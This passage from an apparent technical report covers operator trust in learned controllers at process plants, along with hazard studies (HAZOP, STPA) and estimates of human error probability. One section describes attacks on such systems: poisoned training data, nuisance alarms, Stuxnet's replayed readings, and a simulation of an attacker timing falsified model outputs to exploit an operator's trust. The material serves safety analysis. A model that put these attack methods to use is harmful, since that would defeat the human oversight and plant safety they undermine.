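A true explanation can still mislead. Suppose an advisory model recommends less cooling for the example reactor "because the temperature is steady and the feed rate is low". The operator checks both, finds them correct and approves. The explanation omits the relevant fact, that the feed is more reactive, because the model's inputs don't show it. The temperature of the water leaving the jacket would have revealed the change.

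Agreement between a system's conclusions can persuade people in a similar way. When the used-car model reached the same conclusion from the photographs and the specifications, participants who could see this followed its advice more. When the two conclusions differed, seeing the difference did not change their decisions. The researchers had chosen cars for which the model was right 75% of the time whether or not its conclusions agreed, so agreement did not make its advice more likely to be right. In real systems it often does, and the participants' habit may be more sensible than the experiment suggests.

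*AI Knows Best?* (2025) compares the teaching decisions of tutors and people recruited online. Wrong AI suggestions led both groups to make more wrong decisions than they made without help, even when the suggestions came with written reasoning or highlighted text. When a wrong label appeared alone, tutors were wrong 66% of the time and the online participants 76%.

General suspicion is a poor substitute for checking. In *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026), misleading advice reduced accuracy from 51% to 44% in a dermatology task for professionals and from 51% to 34% in an art task for non-experts. The people who best resisted misleading advice in the art task tended to do worse when the advice was right, perhaps because some of them ignored the aid altogether.

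### Deliberate manipulation

Attackers can deliberately make a learned system mislead the operator. If they falsify measurements, the system may process the data exactly as designed and still produce false output. If they corrupt the training data, the model already contains the error when engineers install it, and its output can be wrong even when every live measurement is genuine. Engineers who test the model on data from the same corrupted source may not find the error.

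Attackers can also try to weaken the operator's trust by causing nuisance alarms. With the fault detector described earlier, 1.9% of alarms were true. Doubling the false alarms would reduce this to 0.9%, giving an operator who had begun to silence the alarm more reason to continue. Ordinary disturbances can have the same effect. Help Net Security's *ICS intrusion detection has blind spots that complicate plant security* reports that a noisy wireless channel can set off detectors that look for unusual message timing, because they cannot distinguish radio interference from an intrusion.

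The best-known case of operators seeing normal readings during an attack is Stuxnet, malicious software that security researchers discovered in 2010. It infected controllers at Iran's uranium enrichment plant in Natanz. One version closed valves so that pressure built up in the centrifuges, and a later one changed their speed. Ralph Langner, a specialist in control-system security, analysed the code and reported in *To Kill a Centrifuge* (2013) that the earlier version recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor readings and replayed them in a loop during the attack, so the control room had no sign of trouble.

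Stuxnet attacked conventional controllers, but it also shows a limit of learned fault detectors. It replayed 21 seconds of recorded normal readings in a loop, and a detector trained on normal readings would have found nothing unusual in those values. Real measurements never repeat exactly every 21 seconds, but a detector would have caught the repetition only if it had been designed to check for it. A pressure gauge connected separately from the infected controllers would have been a more direct check.

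### When the attacker counts on the operator's trust

An attack on a supervised system does harm only if the wrong output gets past the operator. In *Position*, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2025) searched 9,275 papers on adversarial examples (inputs altered to make a model err) and found only nine that dealt seriously with the people who use the model. They then simulated an attacker who takes the user's trust into account.

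The simulated person makes ten decisions in a row with a model's help. The model is right 80% of the time and the person 90%, and their errors are independent. The person follows the model as long as a reliance score stays at 0.7 or above, and otherwise decides alone. After each decision the score changes according to how well the model seemed to do:

new reliance = α·old reliance + (1 − α)·latest rating

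The attacker knows all this and chooses which of the model's outputs to falsify, but cannot deceive the operator directly. In the simulation, damage was greatest with two attacks, and further attacks added nothing or reduced it. Separated attacks worked better than consecutive ones because correct outputs in between partly restored the operator's trust.

Fan and colleagues also derive formulas for a person who stops trusting the model after one bad output. The table applies these formulas to the ten decisions, assuming that every attacked output is wrong.

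| Outputs attacked | Wrong model outputs, of 10 | Wrong final decisions, of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Last one | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| Last two | 3.6 | 2.7 |
| First and last | 3.6 | 2.9 to 3.5 |
| All ten | 10.0 | 1.9 |

Falsifying all ten of the model's outputs reduces the model's own performance the most but the joint performance of the person and the model the least. The person follows the first wrong output, stops trusting the model and makes the other nine decisions alone, with 0.9 errors on average. When only the first and last outputs are false, the person has time to regain trust in the model, and the sooner they do, the more of its ordinary errors they also accept.

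The last row depends heavily on the assumption that the person outperforms the model. If the person were right only 60% of the time, falsifying everything would cause 4.6 wrong decisions instead of 1.9. Getting an operator to abandon a useful system can therefore be an effective attack in itself, particularly if the operator has lost the skill to run the process by hand.

The study involved no real people. Its formulas assume that the latest output dominates the person's trust, but its simulation gives 80% of the weight to past experience. The study also assumes that attackers cannot deceive the person, which is doubtful in a control room because the operator and the software often depend on the same sensors. The simulation counts all ten decisions equally, although an attacker on a plant may need only one wrong decision at a dangerous moment. The useful result for an analyst is that testing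 a model's resistance to attack does not show how well the operator and the model resist it together.

### Using learned detectors against attacks

Learned detectors might catch some manipulation by finding measurements that are inconsistent with each other, but few plants use them for this. Fung, Zeng and Bauer (2025), in *Adopting AI to Protect Industrial Control Systems*, interviewed 18 people who work on protecting such systems. The interviewees often struggled with the steps after detection, especially diagnosing the cause of an alarm. Other barriers were limited data and low trust in suppliers' technology. The researchers recommend pilot projects in which practitioners can test how a model behaves.

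Diagnosis is hard partly because a learned detector may report an anomaly without identifying which sensor or valve someone has manipulated, as Fung, Zeng and Bauer point out in an earlier paper for the NDSS security conference. They tested attribution methods, which are meant to trace an alarm to particular measurements, because it was unclear how well these methods work in practice.

The operator of the example reactor needs to know whether a high temperature reading is real. If it is, the right response is more cooling. If someone has falsified the reading, more cooling may slow the reaction so much that unreacted liquid builds up in the vessel and later reacts all at once. The operator cannot distinguish these cases from an alarm that only indicates something abnormal.

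False alarms are another obstacle. *How Industry Tackles Anomalies during Runtime* (2024) reports interviews with industrial companies, some of which use commercial products for monitoring software. Three participants said that false alarms had led them to ignore the e-mails their tools sent about possible anomalies. Only two of the companies had adopted AI-based detection they had developed themselves, although 80% of the recent industry papers in the study's literature review reported using such methods successfully. Both interview studies record what people say about their work, so neither can show how likely an operator is to respond to a real attack.

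### The 2025 guidance for operational technology

CISA and its partners, which include the Australian, British, Canadian, Dutch, German and New Zealand cybersecurity agencies, published their voluntary guidance on 3 December 2025. BP and several security companies contributed, and some of those companies sell the kind of detection products it discusses.

The agencies list most of the failures that earlier experiments found in other settings: operators miss what the software misses, lose manual skill or suffer from false alarms. They also name model drift, a gradual loss of accuracy as the plant changes. Their most practical advice on misleading outputs is to train staff to check AI outputs against alternative sensors, including human senses and vibration, temperature and voltage readings. Staff should also know beforehand what to do if an output proves wrong.

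For the system itself, they recommend limits at which control returns to conventional automation, logs that separate the AI's actions from those of people and other machines, and contracts that require suppliers to disclose signs that their AI can give improper advice. They prefer designs that send data out of the control network to the AI without giving the AI permanent access to that network. Because of the base-rate problem, operators should also know a detector's rate of false alarms and how it compares with the number of real events.

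The guidance is less settled on explanations. The agencies advise operators to ask for documented reasoning so that they can validate outputs, but they also call it an open question whether current explanation tools, which mainly serve developers, are adequate for operational technology. The experiments with factory workers and radiologists support the second, more cautious statement.

The agencies also want a person involved wherever AI influences control, but they warn that problems can escalate before operators notice them. They do not say how much time or what independent information that person needs. A plant could therefore follow the advice by adding an approval button, without giving the operator any independent information to check the recommendation against.

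## Finding human-machine failures in a hazard study

Before a chemical plant starts up, and again before any major change, a team of engineers and operators goes through the design and lists what could go wrong. The failures on the list get safeguards, and analysts later estimate how likely they are. If nobody on the team considers that an operator might trust a controller when it is wrong, that failure gets no safeguard and is missing from the risk calculation.

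### Guide words and deviations

Most process plants use a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a method that dates from the 1970s chemical industry. *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Conmy and colleagues, 2022) describes the procedure. A team of specialists divides the plant into nodes, each with an intended function. For each node, they combine guide words such as "no", "less", "more" or "early" with attributes such as flow or temperature. Each combination is a possible deviation from the design, and the team looks for its causes, its consequences and ways to prevent it.

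On the cooling line of the example reactor, "less" and "flow" give "less cooling flow". The team might list a failing pump, a blocked pipe, a controller fault and operator error as causes, and overheating as the consequence. The safeguards would be the alarm at 95 °C, the operator's response to it and the shutdown at 110 °C. A careful team would also apply "other than" to the composition of the feed and find that a more reactive feed needs more cooling than the controller provides.

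HAZOP can therefore find the start of the accident, but it is weaker on what the operator does next. According to Water Online (2022), a HAZOP may list "human error" as a cause, while a fuller analysis would also study why the person made the error. An engineer cannot tell from that entry what to change. The method also assumes that problems arise only from deviations. In the example reactor, the controller does what engineers trained it to do and the operator follows a routine that has worked for six months, so there may be no deviation in either.

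*A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (Leveson, 2026) illustrates accidents of this kind with an explosion at Shell's Moerdijk plant in the Netherlands. In 2014, operators were restarting a reactor after a catalyst change and warming it with ethylbenzene, which reacted with the catalyst and produced gas. A protection system closed the gas outlet to keep liquid out of the flare, as designed, which trapped the gas. The pressure then rose too fast for the relief devices, and the reactor exploded even though no safety device had failed.

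The operators had turned up the heat when it was already too high. They thought the reactor was warming too slowly because their displays did not show the rate of temperature rise, and they took the alarms and pressure swings for a normal start-up. Everyone involved believed that ethylbenzene could not react with the catalyst. Tests had once confirmed this, but the catalyst's composition had since changed and nobody had repeated the tests.

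A HAZOP team that shared this belief would have dismissed the reaction as impossible, but so might a team using any other method. The accident is a good reason to study what operators believe, but it does not prove that a different method would have identified the reaction.

### STPA on the example reactor

Nancy Leveson of MIT developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) on the principle that accidents result from inadequate control, whether or not a part has broken. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) divides the analysis into four steps.

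The team begins with the losses it wants to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. A hazard is a state of the whole system that will cause a loss in the worst conditions. For the reactor, the lists could be short:

- L-1: Someone is killed or injured.
- L-2: The plant is damaged.
- H-1: The reaction gives off more heat than the cooling can remove [L-1, L-2].
- H-2: Unreacted liquid builds up in the vessel [L-1, L-2].

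"Controller error" is only one possible cause of a hazard, so it should be left off the list of hazards. Naming causes this early makes it easy to overlook others. The handbook recommends listing no more than about seven to ten hazards. The team then turns each hazard into a constraint, for example that the reaction must not produce heat faster than the cooling can remove it.

In the second step, the team draws the control structure, with the operator at the top, the learned controller below, and the valve and reactor at the bottom. Commands go down and information comes back up. The operator and the controller each have a process model, the set of beliefs on which they base their commands. *STPA intro* (Thomas, 2018) lists its contents as the current state of the process, the ways that state can change and the relationships between the process's variables. Analysts call a person's process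 model a mental model.

The team also checks whether everyone gets the information they need. In the handbook's main example, an aircraft's crew must switch off the brake computer if it malfunctions. The crew therefore has to know about the malfunction, and engineers can have the computer report its faults. The reactor's operator must likewise switch off the controller when its cooling no longer suits the feed, but the controller reports no fault in that case, and nothing on the screen shows that the feed has changed.

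The third step is to look for unsafe control actions by going through four ways in which a command can be unsafe. Analysts write each unsafe action in a fixed pattern that names who acts, what they do and in which situation. *Developing STPA Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) uses the example of a computer giving the shift-to-park command while the vehicle is moving.

| The command is | Learned controller: set the cooling flow | Operator: switch off the controller and set the valve by hand |
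|---|---|---|
| Not given | Does not raise the flow when a more reactive feed arrives [H-1] | Does not override when the controller cools too little [H-1] |
| Given | Raises the flow because the sensor reads too high, which slows the reaction while feed keeps coming in [H-2] | Overrides when the controller is right, and sets too little cooling [H-1] |
| Given too early, too late or in the wrong order | Raises the flow only after the reaction has outrun the cooling [H-1] | Overrides more than ten minutes after the alarm [H-1] |
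| Stopped too soon or continued too long | Reduces the flow while the vessel still holds unreacted liquid [H-1] | Hands back control while the reactive feed is still running [H-1] |

A HAZOP team would normally enter the operator's override as a safeguard, but in the STPA table it can also be a cause of the accident. The table covers only two commands, and each cell could hold several situations, so an analysis of a whole plant soon becomes very long.

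In the fourth step, the team works out why each unsafe action might occur. An operator may fail to override because the shared temperature sensor reads low and no alarm sounds. The operator may ignore an alarm after weeks of false ones, or may see the temperature rising but expect the controller to correct it, as it has before. Analysts following the handbook also consider safe actions that don't work. If the cooling pump is failing, the operator may take over and find the valve already fully open.

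These scenarios need different remedies. A separate sensor would address the first, but not the one in which the operator expects the controller to recover. Analysts write the remedies as requirements, for example that control room staff must be told about a new feed before it reaches the reactor.

### What the operator believes

Basic STPA includes the operator's mental model but gives analysts little guidance on what it might contain. An MIT thesis, *Extending the human controller methodology in systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA)*, added two categories of cause: flawed detection or interpretation of feedback, and "inappropriate affordance of action", which covers controls whose design encourages the wrong action. In the formaldehyde experiment, for example, a participant pressed the emergency shutdown because two buttons were the same blue.

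France and Thomas (2017) extended the method further in *Engineering for Humans* to explain why an unsafe action can look right to the person taking it. The analyst works out how the operator chose the action, what the operator believed about the process, the automation and the surroundings, and where those beliefs came from.

They demonstrate the extension on Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 with 228 people on board. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilot at the controls raised the nose until the aircraft stalled. French investigators found that the stall warning stopped when the measured speed became very low. Raising the nose therefore silenced the warning, which returned when the pilot took the correct action and lowered the nose.

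At the example reactor, the operator may believe that the controller is handling the temperature rise, because it has handled similar ones for six months. A display of the remaining cooling capacity would correct this belief. Engineers may have retrained the controller last week, leaving the operator with an outdated idea of how it reacts, which a notice of each update would correct. Or the operator may have pressed the button for manual control and not noticed that the controller is still controlling the valve. An indicator of whether the operator or the controller is controlling the valve would correct this mistake.

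*Engineering for humans*, France's MIT thesis, also uses the extension to compare how different designs would affect the operator's behaviour. An engineer could use it to choose between two reactor displays before building either. However, the beliefs on the list are still the analyst's guesses, and the method doesn't show how many operators hold them. Simulator sessions or interviews could show whether the guesses are right.

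### Operator and machine side by side

STPA tables can record that an action comes too late, but they contain no timeline. Marilia Ramos, Christoph Thieme, Ingrid Utne and Ali Mosleh developed concurrent task analysis for autonomous ships that people supervise from an onshore control centre. The analyst takes one scenario, breaks each party's work into gathering information, deciding and acting, and sets the tasks side by side. The analyst then marks each task that depends on something the other party does.

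The table applies the idea to the reactor, with the times used earlier for a takeover.

| Minutes after the alarm | Controller | Operator | What the operator depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | Adjusts the valve as it would for the old feed | Notices the alarm | A sensor that reads correctly |
| 1–5 | Opens the valve a little as the temperature rises | Traces the rise to the cooling | A display of the flow and of the cooling still in reserve |
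| 5–6 | Opens it a little more | Decides to take over | Knowing that the controller will not recover by itself |
| 6–7 | Releases the valve | Switches off the controller and opens the valve fully | A valve that keeps its position when the controller lets go |

Two problems appear here that analysts can easily miss when they study the operator and the controller separately. First, while the operator is diagnosing the fault, the controller keeps opening the valve, but not far enough. An operator who sees this may reasonably wait for it to work. The second problem is in the last row. If the controller has the valve 83% open and the valve returns to its usual 50% when the controller switches off, cooling drops just as the operator takes over.

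The approach needs a scenario to start from, so it suits a team that has already identified the dangerous scenarios using STPA or HAZOP. It also becomes laborious when several people and several automatic systems act at once.

### Adding training data and updates

The controller's error at the reactor began long before the alarm, when engineers trained it on data from a single kind of feed. A hazard study limited to the running plant would not cover that decision. Qi and colleagues adapted HAZOP to include such decisions. Their method, HILLS, adds nodes for collecting, labelling and preprocessing data, choosing training settings and installing the model, as well as nodes inside the model itself. They also redefine some guide words. "Less", for example, refers to the amount of data instead of a volume of water.

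HILLS was tried on an underwater vehicle that uses a camera to find its dock. One entry in the analysis gives human mistakes in labelling the training pictures as the cause of low accuracy. The analysis classes this as a latent hazard because it does no harm until the vehicle acts on the result. For the example reactor, applying the guide word "part of" to "data collection" would lead the team to ask which feeds are missing from the two years of plant data.

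Studies of this kind have rarely covered the development of the model. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Dong and colleagues, 2023) reviews 31 papers that applied STPA to systems with machine learning. Only two analysed the development process as well as operation. Road vehicles were the most common subject, and none of the papers lists a process plant. The review also proposes an extension, DeepSTPA, which adds control loops for preparing data, training, evaluation and installation, and demonstrates it on an automatic emergency brake.

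The same analysis can cover model updates. Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025), in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, treat a model update as a control action by the data scientists, which can come too early, before proper testing, or too late. Their example is an app that recommends hiking trails, but the idea also applies to a plant, where unsafe actions would include installing a retrained controller without telling the operators, installing it during a change of feed, and failing to retrain it after a change of supplier.

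Hong and colleagues used a language model to generate 1,159 hazards for the hiking app, which they merged into 50 with human supervision. That is still at least five times as many as the STPA handbook recommends, and they designed controls for only three. Generating a long list takes little effort, but people still have to judge which entries matter.

Analysts also cannot read a learned controller's reasons for an action, so they have to find its failures by experiment. In *RL-STPA*, Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026) do this for a delivery drone trained by reinforcement learning. They divide the flight into take-off and navigation, obstacle avoidance, and landing, and test each phase separately while varying conditions such as sensor noise, delays and wind of up to 40 miles an hour. They use the failures they find to change the training, then repeat the cycle. They say that the method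 gives no formal guarantee.

The tests also cover only the disturbances that someone thought to vary. A team testing the reactor's controller would find its weakness only by varying the reactivity of the feed. Unlike a controller at a plant, the drone had no supervisor. Each cycle of retraining would make the plant's controller more robust but could leave operators with outdated expectations, so the team would also have to repeat its analysis of their beliefs.

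*Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control System* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) examines a planned flight test in which a neural network flies one aircraft in formation with another. An independent filter changes the network's commands as little as possible to prevent a collision, and a safety pilot on board supervises and can take over at any time. If the filter corrects the network smoothly, the pilot may not notice how often the network has been wrong. The arrangement at a plant is close to this one, so a plant team should also consider whether its operators could miss errors that are corrected automatically.

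### Comparing what the methods find

There are few fair comparisons of HAZOP and STPA. Leveson considers the best to be a 2022 comparison using a carbon dioxide removal unit at a fertiliser plant. A qualified HAZOP team studied the unit before it went into operation and produced 436 actions, but missed the requirement that a valve supplying seal gas should close when another part of the plant, the methanator, tripped. This omission contributed to a later hydrogen fire. Afterwards, a separate team of experts who knew nothing about the fire applied STPA to the same design information.

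The comparison shows that a long and competent HAZOP can miss an interaction between working parts. But the unit had already suffered an accident that the HAZOP did not foresee, so the HAZOP was bound to do badly on that flaw. A fair test would also include flaws that HAZOP teams find and STPA teams might miss. Leveson invented STPA and so has an interest in the outcome, though she also calls HAZOP a very powerful method. The flaw was a missing automatic action, so the case does not show which method finds more operator errors.

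Some analysts combine HAZOP-style methods with STPA. In *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support*, Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues (2026) studied a robot that holds patients in position for breast X-rays. They used SHARD, a HAZOP-style method for computer systems, to find technical and procedural deviations, and STPA to find unsafe actions by the people involved. Many of the hazards came from bad timing, premature actions and misunderstandings about what the robot was doing, rather than broken components. A similar split seems sensible for a plant, since engineers already have a HAZOP and could limit STPA to the parts where an operator supervises a machine learning system.

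All these methods are limited by what the team can foresee. Harel (2026), a consultant who proposes an alternative, objects that STPA assumes designers can identify most hazardous scenarios in advance. The objection also applies to HAZOP and is more serious for a controller that changes with each retraining.

### Equinor's framework

A company cannot judge from a list of unsafe actions whether the whole arrangement is acceptable. In *Artificial Intelligence and Major Accident Risk*, Ringstad, Fernandes and Ludvigsen (2025) propose judging AI within the system that their employer, the Norwegian energy company Equinor, already uses to prevent major accidents. That system centres on barriers, which are measures that stop a dangerous event or limit its consequences. A barrier can be technical, such as a shutdown valve, or operational, such as an operator's response to an alarm.

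In their framework, AI can act as a technical barrier, for example by shutting down equipment, monitor the condition of technical barriers, or help operators with safety-critical tasks, such as diagnosing a fault during a flood of alarms. For each role, the company looks for technical problems such as model drift, interaction problems such as over-reliance or rejection, and organisational problems such as unclear responsibilities and loss of skill.

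A hazard study has the advantage that engineers assess the AI at a particular installation, alongside the barriers already in place there. Ringstad and colleagues criticise other approaches because they test models in isolation and treat human oversight as the final safeguard without establishing that it is feasible.

However, the controller of the example reactor does not fit any of the three roles. It runs the process in normal operation, so its error starts the accident instead of failing to stop one. Its good record also weakens the operator's response to the alarm, which is one of the barriers. An assessment organised around barriers could miss this link between the controller's record and the operator's response unless someone deliberately looked for it. The framework is unfinished, and the authors say practical tools for applying it still have to be developed.

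### Can alignment be measured?

Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin (2025), in *The Missing Variable*, want to put the relationship between people, AI and organisation into the risk equation itself. They start from the list of scenarios, frequencies and consequences that defines risk, and add a variable for socio-technical alignment, STA:

R = STA × {(s, f, c)}

STA is greater than 0 and at most 2. A value below 1 means that the AI, the operators and the organisation work well together and reduce the risk, while a value above 1 means that they increase it. STA depends on a technical score for matters such as transparency, a human score for competence and trust, and an organisational score for safety culture and training.

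Flehmig and colleagues use the example of a system for fuelling ships with liquid hydrogen. A model predicts whether escaping gas will reach a flammable concentration within 200 seconds, so that operators can act before the system shuts down automatically. A second design adds a monitor for the model and a check on its input data. Flehmig and colleagues argue that a poorly explained monitor could confuse operators and raise the risk, whereas a conventional calculation would usually treat both additions as lowering it. This is a fair point, but they do not assign a value of STA to either design.

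The equation is also hard to use as it stands, because a list of scenarios cannot be multiplied by a number in the ordinary sense. In the paper, the × stands for "interaction". The simplest reading is to multiply every frequency by STA. Poor alignment could then at most double the risk, while good alignment could reduce it almost to nothing. But in the flight-task experiment described earlier, students whose aid failed to announce an event missed it nearly fourteen times as often as students without an aid.

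Greater trust can also make some accidents more frequent and others less frequent. Suppose that two accidents each happen once in 1,000 years. In one, the operator misses the controller's error, and in the other, the operator wrongly overrides a correct controller. If operators come to trust the controller more, the first might become three times as frequent and the second a third as frequent. The total would rise from 2 to 3.3 accidents in 1,000 years, an STA of about 1.7. But if analysts applied 1.7 to both scenarios, wrong overrides would appear to have become more common, and managers might respond by encouraging operators to trust the controller even more.

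Accidents are too rare to use for measuring STA. If a vessel bursts once in 10,000 years at well-aligned plants and twice as often at others, researchers would need roughly 240,000 reactor-years of records from each group to detect the difference reliably. Questionnaires about trust and safety culture are much easier to collect, but researchers would still have to establish how scores relate to risk. Flehmig and colleagues acknowledge that suitable measures and weights do not yet exist and that their example does not validate STA as a variable.

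They also concede that the conventional equation can already include these influences, though analysts may neglect them. In their hydrogen example, alignment affects the chance that the model gives a correct warning and the chance that operators respond to it. Researchers could estimate both chances in a simulator. An analyst who used those estimates in the calculation and then multiplied by STA would count the effect of alignment twice.

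## Estimating the probability of operator error

A hazard study of the example reactor would list the operator's failure to override a controller that cools too little. To estimate how often this failure leads to a burst vessel, analysts also need the human error probability, the chance that a person fails at a task when it has to be done. Human reliability analysis is the part of a risk assessment that identifies such errors and estimates their probability.

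The analyst begins with a scenario from the risk assessment and defines the failure precisely, for example "the operator does not restore enough cooling before the reactor reaches 110 °C". The analyst then describes what happened beforehand, what the operator can see, what the operator has to do and how much time there is. Conditions that raise or lower the chance of error, such as time pressure or poor displays, are called performance shaping factors. The analyst rates these factors to estimate the probability of the failure, ideally with an uncertainty range.

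The human error probability applies to each occasion, not each hour. If the controller cools too little once in two years and the probability is 0.1, the operator will fail to correct it about once in 20 years. The shutdown system then has to prevent the accident.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) developed two widely used methods, SPAR-H and IDHEAS-ECA, for estimating the probability that a reactor operator will make an error. Neither has a factor for how six months of good results from a learned controller affect an operator's vigilance.

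### SPAR-H

*The SPAR-H Human Reliability Analysis Method* (Gertman, Blackman and colleagues, 2005) divides an operator's work into diagnosis and action. The nominal error probability is 0.01 for a diagnosis and 0.001 for an action. The analyst then rates eight factors: available time, stress, complexity, experience and training, procedures, displays and controls, fitness for duty, and work processes.

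Each rating has a multiplier. Boring and Blackman explain that the multipliers typically stand for nominal, degraded and severely degraded performance, and that some factors also have a rating for better than nominal performance. For example, high stress doubles the probability of a wrong diagnosis, poor procedures multiply it by five, and extensive experience halves it.

If the multipliers combine to 20, simple multiplication turns the nominal 0.01 into 0.2. With larger multipliers the result could exceed one, which is impossible for a probability, so the manual includes a correction:

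P = N·M / (N·(M − 1) + 1)

Here N is the nominal probability and M is the product of the multipliers. For N = 0.01 and M = 20, the result is 0.2/1.19, or 0.168. The correction is equivalent to multiplying the odds instead of the probability. The nominal odds of error are 1 to 99, and multiplying them by 20 gives 20 to 99, or 20 errors in 119 attempts.

The manual prescribes the correction only when three or more factors are worse than nominal. High stress (2), moderate complexity (2) and poor procedures (5) therefore give an error probability of 0.168, while high stress (2) and low training (10) give 0.2, although the product of the multipliers is 20 in both cases.

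This rule can lower the estimated probability of error when conditions get worse. Low training and a poor display each have a multiplier of 10, so together they give a probability of 1, or certain failure. If the analyst adds high stress as a third adverse factor, the correction applies and the estimate drops to 0.67. Applying the correction every time would avoid this.

### One rating that decides the result

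At the example reactor, the operator must recognise that the learned controller's cooling command is wrong. This task is a diagnosis, so its nominal error probability is 0.01. The operator normally needs six minutes to notice the alarm, trace it to the cooling and decide what to do. Nine minutes are available, after subtracting one to act and five for the cooling to work. SPAR-H lowers the probability for extra time only when more than 30 minutes are available, so the multiplier for time is 1.

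Suppose the analyst rates stress as high and the problem as moderately complex, which gives 2 × 2 = 4. The analyst must still rate the displays, and could argue for any of three ratings.

| Rating of the displays | Reason for choosing it | Multiplier | Estimated probability of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | The temperature, valve position and temperature of the water leaving the jacket are all on the screen and correct | 1 | 0.04 |
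| Poor | Nothing shows how much cooling the reaction needs | 10 | 0.29 |
| Missing or misleading | The controller shows a normal status while its command is wrong | 50 | 0.67 |

The highest estimate is about 17 times the lowest. Nobody has measured how often plant operators miss a learned controller's error while its status looks normal, so analysts have no data for choosing between the estimates. In the AutoCAMS experiments, between 20% and 75% of participants accepted the aid's wrong diagnosis. Those figures suggest that the nominal 1% is much too low for this task, but the participants were not experienced plant operators.

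The experience rating could move the estimate in the wrong direction. An analyst might rate an operator who has supervised the controller for a long time as highly experienced, which would lower the middle estimate from 0.29 to 0.17. But if the controller made no visible error in that time, the complacency experiments suggest that the operator may be more likely to miss its first error.

### IDHEAS-ECA

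The NRC's *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment (IDHEAS-ECA)*, published in 2022, describes a more detailed method. The analyst divides the operator's response into critical tasks, all of which must succeed. The analyst then decides which of five mental functions each task requires, and treats the failure of each required function as a failure mode.

| Function | How it could fail at the example reactor |
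|---|---|
| Detection | The operator does not notice the alarm or the rising temperature |
| Understanding | The operator takes the rise for an ordinary disturbance that the controller will correct |
| Decision-making | The operator knows that the cooling is too low but decides to wait |
| Action execution | The operator switches off the controller but sets the wrong valve |
| Interteam coordination | The control room and a field crew misunderstand each other about who will open a valve on site |

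The analyst estimates the probability of each failure mode assuming that the earlier functions succeeded. Recognising the controller's error depends mainly on detection and understanding. The fifth function does not apply because no second team is involved.

The probability of one failure mode is

P = B·[1 + (w₁ − 1) + (w₂ − 1) + …] / R

B is a base probability that depends on how available and reliable the information is, how familiar the situation is and how complex the task is. The method has 17 other factors, including training, staffing and the transparency of the equipment. The weight w of a factor is the error rate under the adverse condition divided by the error rate without that condition. The NRC takes these rates from published experiments and operating records. R is a recovery factor, which lowers the probability if the operator has a chance to notice and correct the mistake.

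IDHEAS-ECA adds the effects of adverse factors, whereas SPAR-H multiplies them. Before any correction, two factors that each raise the error rate tenfold together increase the probability of error by a factor of 19 in IDHEAS-ECA and 100 in SPAR-H. The choice of formula can therefore affect the estimate as much as the ratings do.

For the reactor, assume the following values, which are invented and do not come from the NRC's tables. The three parts of the base probability for understanding are 0.01 for information, 0.03 for an unfamiliar situation and 0.01 for complexity. The chance that at least one of them causes an error is

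B = 1 − 0.99 × 0.97 × 0.99 = 0.049

Poor transparency and a gap in training each have a weight of 2, so the bracket equals 3. Without recovery, the probability of misunderstanding the situation is 0.15. A small chance of missing the alarm, say 0.002, hardly changes this.

### The role of available time

In IDHEAS-ECA, the analyst calculates the chance of responding too late separately and combines it with the chance of a mistake:

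P = 1 − (1 − P꜀)·(1 − Pₜ)

P꜀ is the probability of a mental or manual error when there is enough time, and Pₜ is the probability that the response takes longer than the time available. To estimate Pₜ, the analyst assumes that people work at a normal pace. If haste makes them more likely to err, the analyst includes that effect in P꜀ as time pressure.

Response times vary from crew to crew, and a few crews take much longer than the rest, so the NRC recommends a lognormal distribution. Its standard value for the spread, 0.28 on the logarithmic scale, is derived from actions in nuclear control rooms. With this spread, one crew in 20 needs more than 1.585 times the median time.

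At the reactor, a takeover takes 12 minutes, including five minutes for the cooling to take effect. If 12 minutes is the median, one operator in 20 would need more than 19 minutes. With 15 minutes available, the probability that the takeover takes too long, Pₜ, is 0.21. Combined with the error probability of 0.15, this gives a probability of 0.33 that the operator takes too long, makes an error, or both.

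Even this part of the calculation involves judgement. The NRC includes the process's response in the time required, but an operator's speed does not affect how fast the cooling works. If the spread applies only to the operator's seven minutes of work, for which ten are available, Pₜ falls to 10%. But treating the 15 minutes as exact makes Pₜ too low, because how fast the temperature rises also varies.

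If the controller has already opened the cooling valve fully to compensate for a failing pump, the takeover needs 18 minutes instead of 12. Pₜ then rises from 21% to 74%, although the operator is no less skilled or attentive.

If the temperature climbed half as fast, the operator would have 30 minutes and Pₜ would fall to about 0.05%. But the operator might still believe that the controller would recover, so the overall probability would remain about 0.15 unless the operator later corrected the mistake.

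### Credit for correcting a mistake

The recovery factor R covers such corrections. The NRC allows it to be used only if the operator can still go back and do the task correctly, there is a sign that something is wrong, someone is responsible for watching for that sign, and enough time remains. With 15 minutes available, the operator of the reactor has a margin of three minutes, but a second diagnosis takes four, so R stays at 1 and no credit is given for recovery.

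Thirty minutes leaves time for a second diagnosis, and the temperature keeps rising, so the conditions are met. If the analyst sets R at 5, the probability of misunderstanding the situation falls from 0.15 to 0.03. The NRC gives no reference values for R because the chance of recovery depends on the situation.

At the reactor, the probability of operator error depends largely on trust. An operator who expects the controller to recover may interpret a further rise in the reading as a sign that the controller needs a few more minutes. The NRC warns that recovery from a mistake is less likely if it depends on the same conditions that caused the mistake, but there are no data for calculating how much less likely.

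The NRC also warns against counting the same check twice. Its base error probabilities already come largely from people who checked their own work or had a colleague check it, and the lowest represent what a supervised team can achieve. The reactor has a single operator, so those values may be too low even before the analyst considers the learned controller.

Analysts can disagree about the probability of operator error even when no machine learning system is involved. In *The U.S. HRA Empirical Study* (2016), several teams predicted how nuclear crews would perform in a simulator, and teams that used the same method produced noticeably different estimates.

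### Adding factors for learned systems

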